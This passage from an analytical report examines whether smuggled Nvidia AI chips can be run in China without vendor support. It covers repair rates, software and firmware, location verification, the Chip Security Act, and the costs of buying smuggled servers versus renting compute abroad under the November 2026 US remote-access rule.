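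Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. Three days after Bloomberg's report, it told a press conference that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The company said that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai, that it didn't know how the servers got there, and that it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement. It had required written promises not to divert the servers. It believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments. It would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

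Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped. Gigabyte also said it had an export licence for the shipment to Malaysia, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). If so, the first sale was legal and the diversion came later.

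### How much one rack proves

The serial number makes this much stronger evidence than an anonymous trader's boast. A dishonest borrower could invent a rack to get a loan, but would be unlikely to invent a serial number matching a real GB300 system shipped to Malaysia a year earlier. A borrower could still have copied the number from a rack elsewhere, and no journalist has reported seeing the machine. Most likely, someone moved the rack to China and installed it there despite its size.

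It is less certain whether the rack works. A bank cares mainly about what its collateral would sell for, so the filing doesn't need to include what the rack runs, how well it performs or whether all 72 chips are connected. Shuoyao might be training models on it, renting it out for inference or struggling to repair it. Traces of GB200 or GB300 chips in some Chinese models' published weights are separate evidence and don't by themselves identify this site.

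The number of racks is also unknown. An NVL72 normally costs around $4 million, so $14 million is a surprisingly large loan against one, even if smuggling doubled its price. Shuoyao may have pledged more equipment, or the bank may have had other reasons to trust it. Kezhan's "GB200 server" could be a full rack with 72 chips or a single tray with four.

One GB300 rack is equivalent to about 165 H100s, or around 3 percent of what a developer needs for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would fill more than 240 racks, but there is no public evidence that they went to China. Stanciuc notes that Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, although Bloomberg found later imports. A company could evidently still get large numbers of these chips after losing Nvidia's approval.

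Other records from the same site suggest a larger collection of eight-GPU servers. China Money Network reports that Reuters found up to $270 million of AI servers and modules listed in a central-bank register of loans and leases by companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates. Between May and December 2024, the server-rental company Century Litong signed five leases covering up to 512 servers. The equipment maker Lettall Electronic fully owned Century Litong by the middle of that year. Four of the leases placed the equipment at the Yangtze River Delta site. If every server held eight accelerators, the five leases covered up to about 4,100 accelerators.

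One lease lists 128 servers with 1,024 accelerators and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 quadrillion operations a second. That is a thousand times the 16-bit speed of an H100, H200 or H800 (989 trillion operations a second), so the servers probably contained one of those three chips. Since the H800 was once legal to sell to China, the figure doesn't show that the chips were smuggled, and Reuters found nothing in the records that identifies the chips as banned.

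A separate inventory at the site lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards, enough for a cluster of about 10,000 chips at one card per chip. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 35 percent utilisation could complete a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in about 50 days. But the inventory doesn't show how many of the cards are in use, or whether they belong to one network or several. The cards also suit Hopper servers better than the GB300 rack, which normally uses the next generation of card. If the site has a large training cluster, it is more likely to consist of eight-GPU servers than of smuggled racks.

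## Can a cluster run without the manufacturer's repairs and software?

Nvidia doesn't repair smuggled chips, replace them or help anyone run them, and it argues that this makes data centres built from them unworkable. Evidence from China suggests that data centres built from Hopper chips can work without this support. Independent shops there say they repair hundreds of chips a month, and some banned chips have run around the clock for years. Nvidia's argument is stronger for Blackwell racks and for clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

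### Nvidia's case

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China earlier that year. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that data centres built from smuggled products were "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because they need service and support that Nvidia provides only for authorised products (Export Compliance Daily, *1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*, 2025). Nvidia also said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Engadget, *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

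Nvidia repeated this argument in 2026. Jensen Huang told shareholders in June that AI data centres are huge integrated systems that depend on trusted hardware, software, networking and continuing support, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). In July, a spokesperson called smuggling a "nonstarter" and said diverted products would have "no service, support, or updates", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

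But Nvidia no longer denies that smuggling happens. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips are reaching China illicitly (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Nvidia has an interest in playing down what smuggled chips can do. The Next Web points out that Nvidia's "dead end" argument both reassures Washington and discourages buyers. The argument could still be true, and Nvidia is well placed to know how much help its customers need. But Chinese buyers were paying nearly double the US list price for B300 servers in mid-2026, which they would hardly do if they expected the machines to be useless.

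### How often the chips fail

Meta published an unusually detailed record of failures in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and faulty GPU memory another 72. That gives a yearly rate of chip faults:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent

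This is only a rough guide to how many chips a cluster loses. The paper counted interruptions rather than dead chips, and a chip that stops a run may work again after a reset. Electronics also tend to fail more often in their first months and again as they wear out.

Chinese industry sources told Reuters in July 2025 that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on workload and maintenance (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg). That would mean 20 to 50 percent of chips need repair each year, two to six times Meta's rate. Many of these chips had already run continuously for years. Repair firms also see the worst cases and have a commercial reason to describe demand as strong.

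The next table applies both rates to clusters of different sizes. The last column counts interruptions from all causes, including software and network faults, at Meta's rate.

| Cluster | Chip faults in 90 days, Meta's rate | Chip faults a year, Meta's rate | Repairs a year, Chinese estimate | Average time between interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 chips | 56 | 230 | 500–1,250 | 20 hours |
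| 25,000 chips | 560 | 2,300 | 5,000–12,500 | 2 hours |
| 100,000 chips | 2,240 | 9,100 | 20,000–50,000 | 30 minutes |

Network problems interrupted Meta's training run less often than the estimates in the earlier section on networks would suggest. Switches and cables caused only 35 of the 419 interruptions. If every link had failed once in five years, as Patel and Nishball assumed, about 480 links would have failed in the same period.

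Few comparable public figures exist for large Blackwell clusters. Problems with the first GB200 racks suggest that early Blackwell systems failed more often than Meta's H100s did, and a liquid-cooled rack has more parts that can fail than an air-cooled server.

### Keeping a run going

A fault stops a training run but doesn't destroy it, because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to resume training. After a fault, the operator replaces the broken server with a spare. All the chips then load the last checkpoint and continue from there. The run loses any work done since that checkpoint.

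For a model of GPT-4's size, a checkpoint takes up to 10.8 terabytes. A storage system that writes 200 gigabytes a second needs about a minute to save it. Saving very often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each fault. A standard rule gives the best compromise:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between interruptions)

The share of time a cluster loses is then roughly:

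time to save ÷ interval + (interval ÷ 2 + time to restart) ÷ time between interruptions

Suppose each save stops training for one minute and each restart takes 15 minutes. A cluster of 2,500 chips is interrupted every 20 hours, so it should save every 49 minutes, and it loses about 5 percent of its time. The same software would be impractical on 100,000 chips, where restarts alone would take half the time.

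Better software can shorten both delays. It can copy the checkpoint into the servers' own memory in a few seconds, then write it to storage while the chips resume training. It can also detect a failed server and switch to a spare without waiting for a technician.

| Cluster | Time lost with 1-minute saves and 15-minute restarts | Time lost with 5-second saves and 2-minute restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
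| 2,500 chips | 5% | 1% |
| 25,000 chips | 25% | 5% |
| 100,000 chips | about 75% | 14% |

Meta reported that its 16,384 chips spent more than 90 percent of their time on useful training. By the same rule, a cluster of that size would lose about 18 percent of its time with the slower software and 4 percent with the faster, so the estimates seem reasonable.

None of this depends on Nvidia. Free training software includes checkpointing, and large Chinese companies have the engineers to improve it. But a small firm that relies on standard tools would lose much more from each fault, especially in a large cluster.

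Spare servers can also substitute for Nvidia's repairs during one training run. At Meta's fault rate, a cluster of 2,500 chips would have about 56 chip faults in 90 days. If each fault disabled a whole eight-GPU server and nobody repaired any, the cluster could lose up to 56 of its 313 servers, or 18 percent.

However, the accelerators in these servers are separate modules that a trained technician can unscrew and replace. The technician can therefore move working modules from one broken server into others, so that 56 dead chips put only seven servers out of use. A buyer with ten spare servers could probably finish the run without repairing any chips.

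A cluster of 100,000 chips loses the same proportion, but its operators would have to find and replace about 25 chips every day. They would need technicians on every shift and about 280 servers' worth of spare chips for the 90 days.

### The Chinese repair trade

Over several years the losses add up, so an owner eventually needs repairs or new chips. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. US law forbids Nvidia to repair or replace restricted chips in China. But Chinese law allows anyone to buy, sell and repair them. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen companies were repairing them in mid-2025, according to BNN Bloomberg.

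The larger of the two firms had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. It repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. Its advertising showed a room with space for 256 servers, where it could simulate a customer's data centre to test repaired chips. At eight chips per server, the room could hold 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, although the article doesn't give the number installed.

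The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It could handle up to 200 chips a month and charged about 10 percent of a chip's original price.

These two firms alone could easily have handled repairs for a cluster of 2,500 chips. At Meta's failure rate, the cluster's operator would send them about 19 chips a month for repair, and at the Chinese estimate, between 42 and 104. Repairs at Meta's rate would cost $320,000 to $640,000 a year, less than 1 percent of what the servers would cost even at ordinary prices.

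A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 760 repairs a month at Meta's rate, slightly more than the two firms' combined capacity. At the Chinese estimate, it would need 1,700 to 4,200 a month, which may have been more than the whole repair trade could handle at the time. A company with a cluster that large would do better to set up its own repair workshop.

The firms gave these figures themselves and did not want their names published. They gave the number of chips they can handle, but not the share that work properly afterwards or how long the repairs last.

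### What a shop can and can't mend

Repair shops offer to run software tests, repair fans, diagnose and fix circuit board and memory faults, and replace broken parts. Many faults are outside the processor, in a connector, a solder joint or one of the small components that regulate its power. A technician with a microscope and a soldering station can fix these without Nvidia's help. Shops also salvage valuable components from the dead boards of banned GPUs, as GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes.

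A repair shop cannot fix a failed processor, since only a chip factory can make another one. Failed memory is often nearly as hard to fix. On a gaming card, the memory chips sit separately on the circuit board, so a technician can remove one and solder on another. On an H100, the memory sits in stacks beside the processor in the same sealed package, with thousands of microscopic connections between them. Replacing a stack takes equipment that few companies have. The chip can work around milder memory faults by permanently disabling the small damaged area.

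Based on Meta's figures, a cluster would permanently lose roughly 3 to 9 percent of its chips a year. The low end assumes that a repair shop could fix every faulty GPU except those with faulty memory, and the high end assumes that it could fix none.

A cluster of 2,500 chips would therefore need between 75 and 230 replacements a year, which one typical order from a Chinese vendor could cover. To stay the same size, a cluster of 100,000 would need 3,000 to 9,000 replacements a year, or several unusually large orders.

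The repair trade is good evidence that banned chips can work without Nvidia. The shops have customers because people have run H100s and A100s hard and long enough to wear them out. But the trade is much weaker evidence about large training clusters. A company that rents out ten unconnected servers needs repairs too, and BNN Bloomberg doesn't give the sizes of the clusters the broken chips came from.

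### Blackwell is less certain

The Shenzhen firms said they mainly repaired H100s, along with A100s and other chips the article doesn't name. Traders said at the time that demand was moving to Blackwell B200s. There appear to be no public accounts since then of Chinese shops repairing Blackwell chips.

That may be partly because the chips are still new. Smugglers brought the first large numbers of Blackwells into China in 2025, so if the Chinese estimate of two to five years is right, most won't need repair until 2027 or later. Donor chips should be available by then.

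The basic repair method should stay the same for eight-GPU servers, because B200s and B300s also come as separate modules. Repairing the module itself will probably be harder. Each Blackwell GPU package contains two large pieces of silicon and more memory than an H100 has, so more can fail inside the package, which repair shops can't open.

Racks are a bigger problem. In a GB200 or GB300, two Blackwell chips share a circuit board with a Grace processor, so one dead chip can put three expensive parts out of service. Replacing the board also means repeating some of the leak and link tests that follow installation. The owner can avoid some urgent repairs by running each job on 64 of the rack's 72 chips and keeping two trays in reserve, which leaves 11 percent of the rack's computing power idle.

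### What software a cluster needs

A cluster needs several layers of software between the chips and the program that trains the model. Most of them are free.

| Software | What it does | Availability without Nvidia's support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver and CUDA | Let programs use the chips | Free public downloads |
| NCCL | Moves data between chips during training | Open source |
| Fabric Manager | Sets up NVLink in an eight-GPU server | Free public download |
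| Rack fabric software | Sets up NVLink across an NVL72 | Mostly through Nvidia and server makers |
| InfiniBand subnet manager | Works out routes through an InfiniBand network | Open-source version exists |
| Firmware | Controls chips, boards and network cards at the lowest level | Comes installed; updates mostly through Nvidia and server makers |
| Nvidia AI Enterprise | Adds tested software packages and technical support | Paid subscription |

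Chips in ordinary training servers don't need a paid licence to run. Nvidia AI Enterprise can save work, but a team can train a large model with the free driver, CUDA, NCCL and an open-source framework such as PyTorch. Nvidia's warning that smuggled chips get no updates is only partly right. Their operators can't get technical support or much of the firmware, but they can download the public drivers and communication software, which Nvidia updates regularly for its legal customers.

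Only Nvidia can fix a chip's firmware or write a working replacement, because the chip checks that firmware is signed with Nvidia's secret key before running it. This check doesn't depend on where the chip is, so a smuggled chip can still start up with the firmware it already has.

An owner without firmware updates has to keep running the cluster with known faults. New drivers may eventually require newer firmware, which would leave the owner with old drivers as well. Missing security fixes matter more to companies that rent their servers to strangers than to a laboratory with a closed cluster.

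Losing support from Nvidia's engineers may matter more than losing any file. Some faults only slow a chip down, but others make it return wrong numbers, which can spoil a run before anyone notices. Operators watch for memory errors, overheating, faulty links and mismatched firmware to catch these problems. Nvidia built its own monitoring service partly on two open-source tools, GPUd and Data Center GPU Manager, which anyone can use to collect these signals.

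Interpreting them takes experience. Nvidia's service recommends fixes based partly on what Nvidia has learned from running hundreds of thousands of its own GPUs. A large Chinese company can build up similar knowledge on its legal chips, but a new firm with 2,000 smuggled ones starts with very little of it.

Hopper again has the advantage, because many engineers in China have practised for years on legally bought H20s, which use much of the same software as the H100. They have learned Blackwell mainly on smuggled chips or offshore compute.

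### Can Nvidia see where its chips are?

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can also help show where chips are. Nvidia described the software as optional when announcing it in December 2025. The data-centre operator installs a small program that reports on the chips' health to a website run by Nvidia. The program only reads data and can't change how the chips work, and its source code is public.

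On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are companies that rent out AI chips, and Megaspeed is one of them. Customers will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The announcement gave no start date and didn't list which chips the requirement covers (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). It also didn't explain what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

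The service uses attestation to identify chips reliably. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key stored inside it. Nvidia's servers then check the signature and compare the measurements with the expected values. This proves that the response came from a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware, but doesn't by itself prove where the chip is. Fleet Intelligence can also monitor Hopper chips, but attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service therefore can't use it to verify the Hopper H100s and H200s that make up much of the smuggled stock.

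Another technique measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this technique is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish countries but not neighbouring data centres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server there. A genuine reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 500 kilometres of the server.

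Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, so they don't help with rented offshore compute. Well-resourced adversaries might be able to fake a chip's location.

These checks have little effect on a cluster already running in China, because the owner has no reason to install Nvidia's agent. They are more useful before chips are diverted or soon after. If a company in Malaysia has to account for its chips every month, an auditor can notice that 500 are missing long before the number reaches tens of thousands.

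### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips abroad. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

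Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, announced his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them to the defence package. The package was due for release within days but had not become law by 4 December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about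 his account.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose the kind of mechanism, such as software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections at predictable times would give a dishonest company the chance to prepare, and considers the one-year deadline far too long.

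If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027. It covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad, so it would do little about the several hundred thousand already in China. It could still make those harder to maintain, because a cluster that loses 3 to 9 percent of its chips a year needs a steady supply of replacements, which would be scarcer if tracking made chips harder to divert.

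### Can anyone switch the chips off remotely?

There is no public evidence that Nvidia or the US government can disable a smuggled chip remotely. Nvidia says that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that even if Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software showed that chips were in China, Nvidia couldn't use it to turn them off.

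In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator publicly said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. It also demanded documents about the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The quoted accusation names no experts and contains no technical evidence.

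Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia would say this whether or not it was true, since a hidden switch would alarm customers everywhere. Chinese owners have used banned H100s and A100s for years, which supports the denial but doesn't rule out a switch that nobody has used.

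A shut-off command might also never reach the chips, because a training cluster can work without a direct connection to the internet. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital permit, a design that would affect isolated clusters too. There is no public evidence that any Nvidia chip on sale works this way.

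## Is building with smuggled chips worth it compared with renting abroad?

Until early 2026, a smuggled server was a reasonable purchase because it cost only modestly more in China than in the United States. By late November, prices had risen so much that one server could cost as much as renting the same chips abroad for almost seven years. But the United States had just begun to restrict those rentals. Power and buildings hardly affect the choice, since China has plenty of both.

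### Power and buildings

An NVL72 rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips. An eight-GPU B200 server draws about the same per chip. The table uses 1.9 kilowatts per chip and adds 30 percent for cooling and electrical losses, a cautious allowance for a modern site.

| Cluster | Power for computing equipment | With cooling and losses | Electricity in a year |
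| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 Blackwell chips | 5 MW | 6 MW | 54 GWh |
| 25,000 | 48 MW | 62 MW | 540 GWh |
| 100,000 | 190 MW | 247 MW | 2,200 GWh |

China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the largest of these clusters would increase that by about 0.02 percent. The country added more than 400 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), Chinese data centres used about a quarter of the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres consumed worldwide in 2024, an average of nearly 12 gigawatts. That is about fifty times what the largest cluster would need.

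A training cluster needs its power in one place, though, so national totals don't show whether a particular site could supply one. A cluster of 2,500 chips would take up part of an ordinary commercial data centre, and many Chinese sites have spare room. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that local governments and companies had built hundreds of AI data centres, citing Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Some of that space is unsuitable for liquid-cooled racks, but an owner could put one air-cooled server in each cabinet.

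A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips would need one of the largest sites in China. Huawei's 170-megawatt data centre in Horinger could power between 69,000 and 89,000 of them, depending on whether the 170 megawatts includes cooling. That is about the number needed for a training run of 10^27 operations.

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese sites are already powering smuggled chips in very large numbers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about a million chips if all were H100s, at 1.5 kilowatts each, or 790,000 if all were Blackwells, at 1.9 kilowatts each. Both counts are well above Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025, and much of the data behind the SemiAnalysis figure is private. If the true figure is even half as large, power hasn't stopped Chinese buyers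 from using the chips they can get.

### What a smuggled cluster costs

In 2024, the broker William's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million came to $400,000 per eight-GPU server. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that a server with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000) in China, about 50 percent more than in the United States. Late that year, the newer B300 server sold for about 4 million yuan (about $570,000) in China, compared with about $500,000 in the United States.

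Prices then rose sharply. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million), because a crackdown on smuggling had cut supply while demand was strong. The US price had risen only to about $550,000, according to *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit* in Benzinga. The Financial Times later found that prices had passed 8 million yuan and that servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, had tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* in Tom's Hardware.

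The price of a B300 system had reached $2.8 million by 9 November (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Later that month, sellers were openly asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). These asking prices are the least reliable guide to the cost of a whole cluster, because few buyers may accept them in a panicky market. Somebody who wants hundreds of servers might also get a discount, or might push the price up further.

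Renting abroad is the natural comparison. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that puts the cost of renting a B300 in November at $7.19 per hour, based on an index from Liquid Compute. For one server, the price at which buying and renting cost the same is:

months of rent = server price ÷ (8 chips × $7.19 × 730 hours)

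The denominator is about $42,000 a month. A cluster of 2,500 chips needs 313 servers:

| Price used | Per server | 313 servers | Equivalent offshore rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, April 2026 | $550,000 | $172 million | 13 months |
| China, late 2025 | $570,000 | $179 million | 14 months |
| China, April 2026 | $1 million | $313 million | 24 months |
| China, early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $876 million | 67 months |
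| China, late November 2026, highest | $3.4 million | $1.06 billion | 81 months |

Rents were probably lower when servers were cheaper, so the earlier rows may make buying look slightly too attractive. But a company that bought its servers in late 2025 and used them for three years almost certainly spent less than it would have by renting. To do the same, a company that pays $3.4 million for a server would have to keep it busy for longer than the two to five years that chips usually last before their first repair, according to Chinese industry sources.

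Renting 2,500 chips for a single 90-day training run costs about $39 million. Few developers need chips for only 90 days, because they also run experiments and serve customers. An owner can resell the servers afterwards, and anyone who bought at 4 million yuan in 2025 could have sold at a large profit a year later. The network and electricity barely change the comparison. At the prices given earlier, a two-level network for 2,500 chips costs about $11 million, and a year's electricity costs about $4 million at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

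A developer could also rent smuggled servers inside China. In April 2026, a B300 server there rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Benzinga, or about $4.65 per chip-hour. At that rate, about three years' rent would equal the 7 million yuan purchase price. Renting also avoids owning the hardware, and many Chinese technology companies don't want Nvidia servers on their books because they fear US sanctions, according to Pan and colleagues. It is unclear how many providers could offer 313 servers in one building, already joined by a training network.

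Most companies could not afford a larger cluster at recent prices. The 3,125 servers needed for 25,000 chips would have cost about $3.1 billion in April and $10.6 billion at the highest price in late November. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to invest 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion, in 2026. ByteDance could have paid the April price, but the November price would have used almost half of that budget.

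### Risks the price doesn't cover

A buyer in Shenzhen usually pays for a server that is already in China, so the price includes the smuggler's risk of seizure. A simple formula gives the share of shipments a smuggler can lose before the business stops paying:

highest bearable loss = 1 − purchase price ÷ resale price

At late-2025 prices, a smuggler could lose only about 12 percent of shipments and still break even. That limit rose to 45 percent in April 2026 and to more than 80 percent at the highest November prices. The real limits are lower, because smugglers also pay for freight, storage and middlemen, and some of them go to prison. But seizing one shipment in five would no longer make the trade unprofitable.

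The buyer bears the risk of breakdowns. Repairs are cheap compared with the servers, but some chips can't be repaired, and a cluster of 2,500 chips needs an estimated 75 to 230 replacements a year. At $1 million per server, each chip costs $125,000, so replacements would cost $9 million to $29 million a year. At $3.4 million per server, they would cost $32 million to $98 million. A legitimate owner would usually get replacements free under warranty.

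China's own import policy adds to the uncertainty. In 2026, Chinese customs froze imports of US-approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Some companies reportedly considered buying H200s on the black market because their legal orders were stuck at the border (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*). Beijing has since let in some H200s, but only case by case. Its policy has raised demand for smuggled chips, but may also have made them riskier to bring in, since importers may now have to hide them from Chinese customs.

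### Renting abroad

Chinese companies rent far larger clusters abroad than any they are publicly known to have built from smuggled chips. According to press reports in 2026, a cloud company was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. That many chips would fill 500 NVL72 racks and provide the computing power of at least 80,000 H100s. A 90-day training run using all of them at 35 percent utilisation could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, roughly 20 times as many as GPT-4's training took.

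Alibaba is another reported user. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to a summary in The Business Times. The summary doesn't give the number of chips.

These arrangements had clear advantages over smuggling. The operator bought the servers new, usually in large matching lots, and the manufacturer supported them. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* explains that renting was also generally legal as long as the customer wasn't on a US sanctions list and didn't use the chips for a forbidden purpose. But since November 2023, the US has required a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Chinese companies therefore had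 good reason to rent from a foreign operator instead of buying through their own subsidiary in Singapore.

Renting has drawbacks too. The company has to send its data and model weights abroad, and a foreign government can cut off its access, a risk that became much more serious in November.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a US licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the centre will give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't escape the licence requirement by not asking. The BIS text covers both direct and indirect access, and includes companies whose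 ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS also tells exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed introduced earlier. Dividing it by each chip's score gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

With 333 B200s at 35 percent utilisation, a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 22 months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run experiments and serve customers, but not to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

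Splitting the work over several data centres doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning ones networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. Several sites training one model with a low-communication method would probably count as linked, while ten unconnected sites each running copies of a finished model probably wouldn't. The distinction may be hard to enforce, since low-communication training creates little traffic between sites.

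The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that want to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute, so operators may challenge them.

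BIS decides on licences case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each user. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large ones. An operator that relies on the exemption has to find out whether its customer is using the chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China, according to Nanos and colleagues.

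Nvidia and its distributors began restricting rentals before the rule took effect, and some now go further than the rule does. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November, Nvidia told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China. By 26 November, some sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites a CNBC story.

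### Moonshot and Z.AI

On 26 November, Reuters reported how two leading Chinese developers expected the rule to affect them, citing people familiar with their plans. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months, but expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then appear around the middle of 2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

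Z.AI had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November. It then hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters. At the memory requirement used earlier for GPT-4, training it would take about 18 terabytes, which about 100 B200s could hold. The chips that could be rented within the threshold would therefore be enough to store the model, but far too few to train it quickly.

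Moonshot's forecast allows a rough estimate of what it can use at home. Suppose the time between models depends only on computing power, and a share *s* of that power is abroad:

new interval = old interval ÷ (1 − *s*)

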